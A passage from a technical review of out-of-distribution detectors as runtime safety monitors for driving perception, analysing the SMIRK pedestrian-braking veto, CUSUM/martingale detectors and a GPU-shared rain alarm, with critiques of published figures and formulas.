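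The variation was just as large at a single operating point. Among versions that were more than 95% accurate, the threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images also flagged from 45% to 72% of familiar ones, most of which the model had classified correctly. Poor tuning can explain part of this for two of the detectors, and Henriksson and colleagues suggest retuning them whenever the model's weights change. But the third detector, which uses only the model's confidence and has no settings to tune, also varied.

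An earlier experiment by the same group supports this. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, the share of inputs that a detector could accept while restoring the model's original accuracy varied by up to 5% between training stages at which the model was similarly accurate. Detectors also accepted more unfamiliar images when paired with the most accurate versions of the model, which had begun to overfit (to learn quirks of the training images).

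A model's accuracy can't show whether the old threshold still fits, so the team has to repeat the whole procedure after every update. This applies even to an autoencoder that never uses the primary model. The autoencoder's scores don't change, but the updated model is right and wrong on different inputs, so the calibration set of correct detections changes. The team also needs fresh test data from time to time, because each time it adjusts a threshold in response to test results, the test set becomes a little more like calibration data and its results become too favourable.

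### From single frames to flags per hour

At 10 frames a second, a needless-flag rate of 1% produces 360 needless flags an hour. A simple remedy is to act only after three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, this would leave 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 needless overrides an hour, or about one every 28 hours.

Successive frames are correlated, because an odd-looking sign that raises the score in one frame will usually still be there in the next. If needless flags came in runs of ten frames, the 360 flags would form 36 runs an hour, and every run would pass the three-frame test. That is a thousand times the estimate for independent frames. In Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, scores stayed correlated for about nine frames (nearly half a second) in a braking simulation at 20 frames a second,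 and for about six frames (almost a second) in real driving recordings at 7 frames a second.

The three-frame rule has a price as well. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 4 metres. The rule also catches fewer hazards. If the detector flags 60% of the frames that show a hazard, independently of one another, it flags all of the first three only 22% of the time. (SMIRK's veto works differently, since an object that it has rejected stays rejected.)

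A team can avoid assuming that frames are independent by calibrating on whole drives. Schirmer and colleagues do the equivalent for language models, counting a sequence as flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any step. For a car, the team could record 99 one-hour drives without hazards, take the highest score from each, and set the threshold at the highest of those 99 scores. On average, at most 1% of similar drives would then contain a needless flag. The drives still have to be exchangeable, and the detector may miss many hazards at such a high threshold.

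### Martingale and CUSUM detectors

The three-frame rule treats a score just above the threshold like an extreme one. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a detector that also takes into account how extreme the scores are. They tested it on a simulated car whose primary model estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle ahead. The model had learned from 8,160 images with little or no rain, and another 2,040 such images served for calibration. For each frame, the detector works as follows:

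1. A variational autoencoder reconstructs the frame N times, with small random variations. The squared error of each reconstruction is a score.
2. The detector turns each score into a p-value by comparing it with the calibration scores.
3. It combines the N p-values into one number, M = ∫₀¹ [ε p₁^(ε−1) × … × ε p_N^(ε−1)] dε.
4. It adds up the evidence over time with S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ), and raises a flag when S_t exceeds a threshold τ.

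The formula in step 3 is easiest to understand as a series of bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the bettor's money by ε p^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. For familiar inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average factor is 1 and the bettor can't expect to gain. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the team doesn't have to choose one.

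Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M below 1, while ten p-values of 0.01 give an M of about 180 million (natural logarithm 19). Without the "+1" in the p-value formula, a frame that scores higher than every calibration image would get a p-value of zero, which would make M infinite.

Step 4 is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure. The allowance δ stops S from building up on familiar frames. One setting Cai and Koutsoukos tested was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If log M stays at 19, S rises by 13 with each frame and reaches 156 after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. A speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructs badly also makes log M rise, but S falls again once the car has passed the sign. The journal version reports that without CUSUM, the values of M for familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by about 32%.

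If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the bettor's money would be a true martingale, and the chance of it ever reaching 100 times its starting value would be at most 1%. This detector has no such guarantee, because all N reconstructions come from the same frame and their p-values are not independent. The values of δ and τ are therefore set by trial and error. The 2020 paper treated the p-values as independent, which Cai and Koutsoukos corrected in 2022.

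A second version replaces the autoencoder with a deep SVDD network, which learns to map familiar images close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. This network gives only one score per frame, so the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames and compares log M directly with a threshold.

### Results in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 short episodes in which the car approached the stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 of them, the rain grew heavier than any in the training images. At every setting they report, the autoencoder and deep SVDD versions each flagged all 92 and at most 2 of the other 108. The average delay after the rain left the training range was 18 to 20 frames with the autoencoder and 12 to 21 with deep SVDD. The best deep SVDD setting flagged none of the 108 and had an average delay of 13 frames, or two thirds of a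 second. A lower threshold shortened the delay but sometimes added a false alarm.

These are good results from a small test. An episode lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 familiar ones total about 13 minutes of driving. Even with no flags in that time, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for settings that gave short delays, apparently on the same episodes, which would make the results look better than they would be on new ones. Because they stopped each episode at the first flag, the test doesn't show whether braking then would have prevented a collision.

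The autoencoder was too slow to use with 20 reconstructions, because it took 75 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. Deep SVDD took about 2 milliseconds per frame.

The detector also flags changes that do no harm. In another experiment, lines were painted on the road to steer a simulated self-driving car off course. The detector flagged all 105 episodes, although the car crashed in only 69. To reduce such flags, Cai and Koutsoukos later gave more weight to the parts of the image that most influence the primary model. In the rain test, this made the autoencoder version flag the rain 4 to 5 frames later. They argue that the later flags match the primary model's errors better, because slightly too much rain hardly affects that model's distance estimates.

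The method also worked on real recordings. After training on a motorway drive in cloudy weather, it flagged none of 50 similar episodes and missed at most 1 of 50 from sunny residential streets, with average delays of 1.4 to 2 seconds. But those two settings look very different in every frame, and new objects are harder to detect than new surroundings. Koutsoukos reports in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that a related detector, trained on airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, had an AUROC of only about 85% when it had to recognise people as unfamiliar.

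## A veto tested: pedestrian braking in the SMIRK demonstrator

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's requirements, code and data, and counted its correct and wrong detections with and without the autoencoder. We can use these counts to work out which pedestrians the system missed because of the veto, and how common pedestrians would have to be before the veto did more harm than good.

### From radar to brake

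SMIRK takes five steps before it brakes:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software estimates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. The next step follows only if this time is under four seconds.
2. YOLOv5, the primary model, checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If YOLOv5 reports one, the autoencoder scores the detection.
4. A rule check removes physical impossibilities, such as flying pedestrians.
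5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

Steps 2 to 4 can only prevent braking, so each can add misses. None of them runs if the radar detects nothing. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80-metre range that most of the requirements cover.

### Why the designers chose a veto

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but controllability is also very high because the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking", the severity is high and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

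When SMIRK misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, but ghost braking creates a new danger.

This argument fits public roads better than SMIRK's operational design domain, which excludes all other traffic, so a false alarm there can't cause a rear-end collision. The "ghost" is also a real object that the radar has found in the car's path, and braking for it may be sensible. Borg and colleagues count this braking as an error because they assume the car has other systems for animals and obstacles.

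SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To cover the "only if" part, the designers required the perception component to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. But the autoencoder measures only that resemblance, not whether a detection is false.

### Fitting the autoencoder to the task

The designers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object hardly affected the score because the background filled most of the picture. They then used only the area around the detected object and tried three ways of giving it a fixed shape:

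- cutting out a square around the centre of the box
- padding the whole box with grey to make a square
- stretching the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian

Stretching worked best, and SMIRK uses it. The score now depends mainly on the object, so it is probably worse at detecting unusual light and weather.

The threshold of 0.004 rejects roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. If the scores separated the two groups perfectly, it would reject every outlier and nothing else. But this method ignores how harmful it is to reject a valid image or accept an outlier. The validation images also showed the same three human figures as the training images, so they couldn't test how the autoencoder would score an unfamiliar person.

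At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably separate people from cylinders, the only shape in the development data. Borg and colleagues blame a shortage of close-up training images. They compared the scores at all distances with those beyond 10, 20 and 30 metres. The autoencoder separated the two very well beyond 30 metres, but a longer minimum distance would have left more objects unchecked. They chose a minimum of 10 metres, so the autoencoder does not check anything closer.

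### The two tests

In all the recorded data, the car stands still while one figure or shape moves in a straight line. Each of eight human figures goes through the same 616 scenarios, which vary its speed, direction and distance. Each of five shapes crosses the road 20 times. The designers divided the figures and shapes into three groups:

| Data | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
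| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers who had taken no part in building the model led the independent verification.

The results count single images, not encounters. A missed image shows a pedestrian but has no accepted box that fits well enough. A false positive is a box around a shape, or one that fits a real person badly. Within 80 metres, the results were:

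| Test | False positives, model alone | False positives with veto | Missed images, model alone | Missed images with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the veto removed about 22 false positives for each additional image it caused the system to miss. In the verification, it caused the system to miss nine additional images for each false positive it removed.

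As intended, the veto cancelled every detection of a shape in both tests, 306 in the verification and 428 in the internal test. The remaining false positives were badly fitting boxes around real people. Borg and colleagues describe the 330 false positives in the verification as roughly half pyramids and half children, but their breakdown by type of pedestrian allows for only 24 images of people, so the other 306 showed shapes.

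### Who the veto missed

Before the test, the child seemed an obvious candidate for rejection, because the training data contained only adults. The counts by type of pedestrian show that the veto mostly affected someone else. These figures cover all distances:

| Figure | Images | Missed by model alone | Missed with veto | Added by veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 | 13 |
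| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Borg and colleagues label the last group "males", but the data split shows that the construction worker is the only man in the verification data, and the group's size matches a single pedestrian figure. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the 2,762 missed images that the veto added.

YOLOv5 missed the construction worker less often than either of the others, so the rejections were needless flags on the person it recognised best. The worker's clothing most likely caused the rejections, since the other adults made the same movements at the same distances. A car is also especially likely to encounter road workers in its path.

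The child's total is high for a different reason. YOLOv5 often fails to detect a child more than 80 metres away, who covers very few pixels, and 4,035 of the 4,329 missed images come from that range.

In the verification data, the veto also cancelled 2.1% of the correct detections of running pedestrians, compared with 1.1% for walking ones. All 21 correct detections that it cancelled in the internal test showed runners. This may be partly because a runner's wide box has to be squeezed into the proportions of an average pedestrian. The veto also cancelled 7% of the correct detections of people at the edge of the picture in the verification data, although this accounts for only 61 images.

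In both tests, every miss the veto added was within 50 metres, and beyond that distance it still removed many false detections. If it had applied only to objects at least 50 metres away, it would have cancelled about half of the 306 detections of shapes in the verification without adding any misses. A designer would have to confirm this limit on new data, because it comes from the test results.

### Whether SMIRK met its requirements

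Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. Here are the four that concern detection errors, with the results from the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Model alone | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
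| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The 3.2% corresponds to 2,927 missed images. One table in the paper gives 2,972, but the drop in correct detections confirms the lower number.)

YOLOv5 alone exceeded the limit on false positives, so SMIRK needed the veto to pass. But this measure depends heavily on the mix of test images. Shapes appear in only 708 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres, and YOLOv5 falsely detected a pedestrian in 43% of those 708. With a third as many shape images, YOLOv5 would have passed without the veto, even though it would have mistaken shapes for pedestrians just as often.

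The result for five-image sequences is doubtful. The original requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the results tables allow 3%. Under the 1% limit, YOLOv5 passes on its own but fails once the veto is added. One of the limits may be a mistake, but the safety case needs to specify which one applies.

Averaging across the three pedestrian figures also hides that the construction worker's miss rate is over the 7% limit. All the figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. The veto cancelled 2,546 correct detections in the worker's images, which puts the worker's miss rate between 8% and 9%, depending on whether the calculation includes images with nobody in view. The average stays at 3.2% because the veto rarely rejected the other two figures.

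Borg and colleagues separately checked children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. Children have the most misses overall, but nearly all of these occur outside the operational design domain. Inside it, the construction worker was the group to check, particularly because SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

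### How common pedestrians would have to be

The veto added nine misses for every false positive it removed, but this ratio depends on which images the designers put in the test, so it is not clear evidence against the veto. Pedestrians appear in 97% of the verification images. Most of the others show an empty road, and only 1,000 come from scenarios with shapes.

YOLOv5 falsely detected a pedestrian in 456 of the 1,000 shape images (46%), and the veto cancelled all of these detections. It also cancelled correct detections in 1.36% of the pedestrian images. If half of the objects that reached the camera check were pedestrians, and each image counted as a separate encounter, the veto would remove about 33 false alarms for each miss it added.

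The cost rule then gives the share of pedestrians below which the veto is worthwhile:

| Cost of a miss | Limit with the average of the three figures | Limit if every pedestrian were like the construction worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 false alarms | 92% | 80% |
| 20 false alarms | 63% | 38% |
| 100 false alarms | 25% | 11% |
| 300 false alarms | 10% | 4% |

These shares refer only to objects that the radar has already found on a collision course. If one miss counts as much as three false alarms, the veto is worthwhile unless almost all of these objects are pedestrians. If one miss counts as much as 300 false alarms, the veto is worthwhile only if fewer than one in ten of them are pedestrians.

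The table favours the veto because YOLOv5 so often mistook the shapes for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues mention pyramids among the false positives but not cubes. If all 456 detections were of pyramids, and each shape supplied half of the 1,000 images, YOLOv5 mistook about nine in ten pyramids for pedestrians and no cubes. The average of 46% is a poor guide to the error rate for the bins, branches and animals on a country road. If YOLOv5 reported a pedestrian for only 1% of such objects, the 92% limit would fall to 20%, even if the veto cancelled every false detection.

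### "Once an anomaly, always an anomaly"

The calculation also treats each image as a separate decision, but SMIRK does not. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, that object stays rejected regardless of later images, a rule Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". They justify the rule on the grounds that only one object appears at a time in the operational design domain.

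The rule makes a needless flag much more harmful. SMIRK receives ten images a second. Without the rule, a pedestrian rejected in the first image could pass the check in the second, and the car would start braking a tenth of a second late. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 2 metres in that time. With the rule, the same rejection prevents SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian at all.

The delay without the rule would often be longer, because rejections come in runs. In the verification data, the veto added 2,762 missed images and 3,298 five-image sequences with at least two misses. Isolated misses would have added almost no such sequences. An unbroken run of L misses adds L + 2 such sequences, so the totals fit about 270 runs averaging ten images, or one second. This estimate is rough and comes from a stationary camera. The view from a moving car would change faster, so the runs might be shorter.

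The rule does prevent false alarms. Suppose the autoencoder accepts a false detection in 1% of images, independently each time. Without the rule, there would be a 33% chance of at least one acceptance over four seconds, or 40 images, and one is enough to start the brakes. The rule also matters within 10 metres, where the autoencoder isn't used. Without it, the car would brake for a cone rejected at 40 metres if YOLOv5 still reported a pedestrian at 9 metres. But a construction worker rejected at 40 metres also stays rejected at 9 metres, where the designers considered the autoencoder too unreliable to use.

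The danger is greatest when the first check happens at short range. If the car and the pedestrian approach each other at more than 45 km/h, they are over 50 metres apart four seconds before a collision. At that distance, the veto rejected no correct detection in either test, and the first accepted image starts the braking. At lower speeds, or when someone steps into the road late, the first check happens at a range where the veto rejected the construction worker in about 9% of images.

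The requirements don't reflect this difference. A limit of 7% on missed images is tolerable if each miss causes a delay of a tenth of a second. If one rejected image can make the system miss the whole encounter, the requirement should limit missed encounters instead. The published totals don't show how many encounters that would be, because the worker's 2,546 rejected images could come from about 23 of the 616 scenarios or be spread over all of them.

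### Tests of the whole system

Borg and colleagues also ran the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK began braking at the first possible image in all of them, so the veto never delayed or prevented braking. The car still hit the pedestrian in two cases. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the speed from 11 to about 3 m/s.

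In another 13 encounters, a shape was on a collision course and SMIRK never braked. Borg and colleagues then repeated all 38 encounters, randomly changing the numerical settings by up to 10%, and again found no failures.

These results are encouraging, but they don't contradict the image counts. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 pedestrian encounters, and three of those begin within 50 metres. Counting repeats, the veto had six chances to reject the worker at close range. If it did so in 9% of such encounters, there would still be a 57% chance of no rejections in six. Even 50 randomly chosen encounters without a rejection would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an overall rejection rate above about 6%. The designers selected these encounters to cover combinations of distance, speed and direction, not at random.

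### How far the results carry over

The verification data contain more than 200,000 images but only three people and two shapes. More images of the same construction worker would give a more precise rate for that worker but no information about a cyclist or someone in a long coat. Including the internal test brings the total to five new people and four new shapes, and the veto often rejected one of the five people. Five people are far too few to estimate what share of real pedestrians the autoencoder would reject.

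The simulated world is also unusually plain. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears unless a script adds it, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits the variety of non-pedestrian objects. All the human figures share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so the radar stage was tested on little variety too. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, says nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

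Real images would probably make the autoencoder's task harder. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), which draws on the design of SMIRK's detector and several other experiments, reports that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs moved closer together as the images became more realistic. Methods that had worked on small pictures often needed considerable tuning. Henriksson also suggests running a detector in "shadow mode" during road tests, where it has no control over the car and only picks out unusual images as new test cases. For SMIRK, this could have revealed the problem with the construction worker before the detector was allowed to veto anything.

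Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, extended the data to groups of people by building MoreSMIRK, a collection of 104 simulated crossing patterns with up to three pedestrians coming from each side. They use it to classify crossings in real video and suggest that their method could also serve as an OOD detector. Groups would complicate SMIRK's veto, because permanent rejection is simple only with one object. With several, the software would have to track which person it had rejected. If two people passed each other and the tracker confused them, the rejection could move to someone the autoencoder had accepted.

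The images are public through AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, and RISE publishes the code. Anyone with both could replay the 616 scenarios with the construction worker and count how often the first detection within the four-second limit is rejected. That would give the share of encounters in which the car never brakes, which matters more for a pedestrian than the rate per image.

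## An alarm tested: emergency braking in simulated rain

SMIRK's detector can only prevent braking, whereas Yuhas and Easwaran tested one that acts as an alarm. Their emergency-braking system brakes if either the perception model reports an object or the OOD detector flags the image. Both run on one small processor, so the detector takes computing time from the model, and the delay can make the model miss a hazard it would otherwise have recognised.

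The primary model is YOLOv7-tiny, which detects pedestrians and vehicles in images from one camera. It runs on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer whose graphics processor (GPU) has to finish one network before starting the other. Yuhas and Easwaran run the detector first, because YOLO uses nearly all the available time and the detector might otherwise never run. At 4 images a second (4 Hz), both have to finish within 250 milliseconds. If either is late, the system discards that component's work and continues as if it had reported nothing.

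### How a late result becomes a miss

In the fault tree, the system misses a hazard only if both YOLO and the detector fail, but either one alone can cause needless braking. YOLO can fail by overlooking the object, the detector can fail by accepting the image, and either can fail by finishing late. If the detector flags an image of an empty road, the car brakes needlessly even if the image was unfamiliar.

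Lateness can be added to the alarm formulas. Let w be the probability that the model is late and v the probability that the detector is. If all the failures are independent, then

misses = [w + (1 − w)(1 − t)] × [v + (1 − v)(1 − c)]

false alarms = 1 − [1 − (1 − w)f] × [1 − (1 − v)d]

An alarm can add misses when it shares a processor with the model, though not when computing time is unlimited. In the 10,000-encounter example, the alarm reduces misses from 5% to 3% if neither the model nor the detector is ever late. If running the detector makes the model late on 10% of frames, the system misses 8.7% of hazards, compared with 5% for the model alone. The alarm no longer reduces misses once it makes the model late on about 3.5% of frames.

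Lateness also lowers the false-alarm rate, because a late component can't trigger the brakes. For this reason, Yuhas and Easwaran chose not to act on late results. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues instead that the system should detect an impending deadline miss while it is running and trigger a fail-safe that is certain to execute. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, apply a similar idea to motion planning, with a "time safeguard" that checks the timing of the planner's outputs as well as their content. The fail-safe would have to be mild, because if the car braked hard for every late frame, each percentage point of lateness would add about 97 false alarms to the 10,000-encounter example.

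### Independence and two doubtful formulas

Yuhas and Easwaran list eight assumptions, including that correct decisions carry negligible risk and that braking always avoids the hazard. The result depends most on the assumption that the two components err independently.

Rain breaks this assumption because it affects both components. Suppose four frames in five show heavy rain. YOLO overlooks 5% of objects in light rain and 35% in heavy rain, while the detector flags 5% of light-rain frames and 95% of heavy-rain ones. On average, YOLO overlooks 29% of objects and the detector accepts 23% of frames, so assuming independence gives a system miss rate of 6.7%. The true rate is 2.4%, because the detector flags most of the frames on which YOLO does badly. Assuming independence therefore understates the alarm's benefit here. Within a single rain level it could overstate the benefit, for example if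 the detector tends to accept the frames in which a distant figure is hardest to see.

The model also treats successive frames as independent, which Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge is unrealistic. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame and brakes in the next loses a quarter of a second, but the calculation weights that miss as heavily as a collision. It gives too little weight to needless flags, which in steady rain would come in long runs and could bring the car to a standstill.

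Two of the published formulas also look wrong. The formula for YOLO alone counts every late frame as a miss, even on an empty road, while the one for the combined system counts only late frames that contain an object. This makes YOLO alone look worse than it is. The combined formula should multiply the rate at which YOLO overlooks objects by the probability that the detector doesn't brake when YOLO is on time. Instead, it multiplies that rate by

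P(detector doesn't brake) − P(detector doesn't brake, given that YOLO is late)

If the detector fails to brake on 23% of frames whether or not YOLO is late, the difference is zero, and the miss rate excludes the objects that YOLO overlooks. This may only be a misprint, but if the calculation contained the same error, the reported risk of the combined system is too low. A team can avoid the problem by running both components on the same labelled frames and counting how often neither one brakes.

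### The images and the designs

Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 clips in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, with its autopilot driving. Each clip lasts about 17 seconds and has 500 frames, for a total of 50,000 images. They added artificial rain at ten strengths from 0% to 90%, with ten clips at each strength. They took the rain method from Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier study of how to balance a detector's accuracy against its response time.

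Both networks were trained only on images with 0% or 10% rain. The other eight rain strengths counted as out-of-distribution because YOLO's performance began to fall above 10%. All 20 light-rain clips supplied training images, so any light-rain test frames came from drives also used for training. Each strength has its own clips, so differences in results between strengths could partly reflect differences in traffic.

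The test counts a frame as hazardous if it shows any pedestrian or vehicle, even one the car is not about to hit, such as a car in the opposite lane. SMIRK's radar first selects objects on a collision course, but this system has no such step, so much of the braking that the test counts as correct would be needless in town traffic.

Yuhas and Easwaran compared designs by their risk per frame:

risk = 3 × P(miss) + 1 × P(needless braking)

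They gave a miss a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. These numbers resemble the ISO 26262 severity ranks S3 and S1, so they are weak evidence that a miss is three times as bad as needless braking.

The search varied the type of detector, the size of the images given to each network, and both thresholds. Thresholds can be changed without retraining because the stored scores can be reused, but each new image size requires training a new network. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the most promising design to try next based on the results so far. Each design had to use no more GPU time on average than YOLO alone.

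| | YOLO alone, 4 Hz | With detector, 4 Hz | With detector, 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk found | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| YOLO image size (pixels) | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| YOLO confidence cut-off | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Detector image size (pixels) | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Average GPU use | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

At 5 Hz, no design was feasible on this hardware. At 4 Hz, YOLO's input images had to have 31% fewer pixels to make room for the detector. The 3 Hz result is slightly worse than the 4 Hz result, even though the 4 Hz design would also have met the 3 Hz deadline. The search may have missed the best design, or the networks may have trained less well that time, so small differences between these risks mean little.

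Both winning designs use a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that needs only its compressing half during operation. A detector that reconstructed the whole image was late too often to be among the winners. The β-VAE reduces the image to 50 numbers, and Yuhas and Easwaran used the one that responded most strongly to rain. The detector is therefore in effect a rain sensor, and an image of 16 × 16 pixels has too little detail for it to detect much else. The test doesn't show whether an alarm would catch unfamiliar objects or weather the designers hadn't anticipated.

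### What the fall in risk means

Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%, which is the difference between the two risks (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233). The relative reduction is 0.4233/0.6337, or about 67%, so the published percentage understates the improvement on the study's own measure.

Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking. At a severity of 1, that puts needless braking at between 10.5% and 21% of all frames, and misses below 3.5%. How bad this is depends on how many frames were empty, since only an empty frame can produce needless braking. Yuhas and Easwaran don't report that number, but the risks they publish narrow it down:

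| Frames with an object | Risk of braking on every frame | Empty frames on which the tested design braked |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.15 | 70–100% |
| 79% | 0.21 | 50–100% |
| 74% | 0.26 | 40–81% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 21–42% |
| 37% | 0.63 | 17–33% |

If the detector flagged all eight heavier rain levels, it flagged at least 80% of the frames. The risk could then be 0.2104 only if about 74% or more of the frames contained an object. In that case, a system that ignored the camera and braked on every frame would have had a risk of at most 0.26, possibly lower than that of the tested design.

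The result for YOLO alone suggests that fewer frames contained an object. With a confidence cut-off of zero, YOLO reports something in every image, so the car brakes on every frame. Yuhas and Easwaran tried the full range of cut-offs, and the lowest risk they found was 0.6337. If YOLO was rarely late when given small images, braking on every frame must have had a risk of at least about 0.63, so at most 37% of the frames contained an object. In that case the detector flagged no more than about four in ten of the heavy-rain frames. The two estimates are compatible only if YOLO was late on at least 13% of frames even with small images.

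So either the test images made constant braking look good, or the detector accepted most of the heavy-rain images. Either way, the design braked on more than one empty frame in ten, or at least once every two and a half seconds on average at 4 Hz.

### The same design on an empty wet road

On an empty road in heavy rain, a detector that works as intended flags every frame. The risk is then 1 per frame, almost five times the published figure, and all of it comes from needless braking. The car stops when the rain gets heavy and doesn't move until the rain eases, so its availability is zero.

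A few hazards would make little difference. With a miss weighted at 3, braking on every frame is better than never braking only if more than 25% of frames contain a hazard. If one frame in 100 contains a hazard, braking on every frame has a risk of 0.99 and never braking has a risk of 0.03. The test favoured the alarm because objects were common in the images and any visible vehicle counted as a hazard.

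A rain detector is better suited to a milder fallback, such as driving more slowly, but Yuhas and Easwaran's model allows only emergency braking or no action.

### Finding computing time for both

Later researchers have tried to run a detector without delaying the primary model. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) made detectors smaller by removing layers, setting unimportant weights to zero and storing numbers less precisely. On a Jetson Nano, they cut the running time of a β-VAE by 38% while its AUROC fell by 1%. For a detector that looks for unusual motion, they cut running time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, and kept the AUROC within 5% of the original. Their method needs some out-of-distribution images at design time to check how much compression the detector tolerates.

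The β-VAE had problems with both speed and false alarms. Before compression, it detected 95.5% of images that were brighter than its training data but flagged 25% of familiar ones. At that rate, a detector would add over 2,400 false alarms to the 10,000-encounter example.

Moving the detector to the CPU leaves the GPU free for the primary model. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, did this with a rain detector on a Jetson Nano. Compressing the detector by half cut its average running time from 132 to 54 milliseconds, but its AUROC fell from 97% to about 86%. This is a large loss, because the chance of ranking a random pair of images wrongly rises from 3% to about 14%. The original detector would already fit within a 250-millisecond deadline on average, so a team working at 4 Hz may not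 need the compression.

Engineers can also change how programs share the GPU. In a test described in *VUDA* (2026), a network that labels street scenes shared a more powerful Jetson with a graphics program. The network missed its 33-millisecond deadline on 80% of images when the two programs took turns, but finished all 1,861 runs on time when each had its own part of the GPU. The slowest of those runs took 31.6 milliseconds. Taking turns was good enough when the graphics load was lighter. *UrgenGo* (2025) gives urgent work priority instead, and reduced the share of missed deadlines by 61% on a self-driving bus.

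A detector's speed on its own is therefore a poor guide to whether the detector and perception model will meet their deadlines together. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) reports a camera monitor that processes 440 images a second, averaged over 300 runs. Designers also need the slowest times, measured while the perception model is running on the same processor.

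Running a safety monitor on separate hardware avoids most of its competition with perception for computing resources. In the forklift safety system described in NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile*, the two share one computer, but the monitor analyses its three camera streams on a dedicated vision processor. It used 46% of one of that processor's cores and 24% of the other, and ran no computations on the GPU. The monitor still shares the memory and the video decoder with perception, so a memory or decoder fault could affect both.

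## Measuring the monitored system instead of the detector

The SMIRK and rain studies mostly counted images, so estimating how often the car would hit someone or stop unnecessarily required extra assumptions. A test can measure those outcomes directly by running the system with and without its monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures based on this comparison.

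### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The tester gives each input two scores. The safety score S adds up how safe the situation is from that moment to the end of the run. The mission score M adds up the system's progress with its job, such as the time a car spends moving. The tester calculates both scores for the primary model alone and for the model with its monitor, then calculates S again for an imaginary perfect model that always gives the true answer. The three measures are averages over all test inputs:

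Safety Gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(model alone)]

Residual Hazard = average of [S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)]

Availability Cost = average of [M(model alone) − M(with monitor)]

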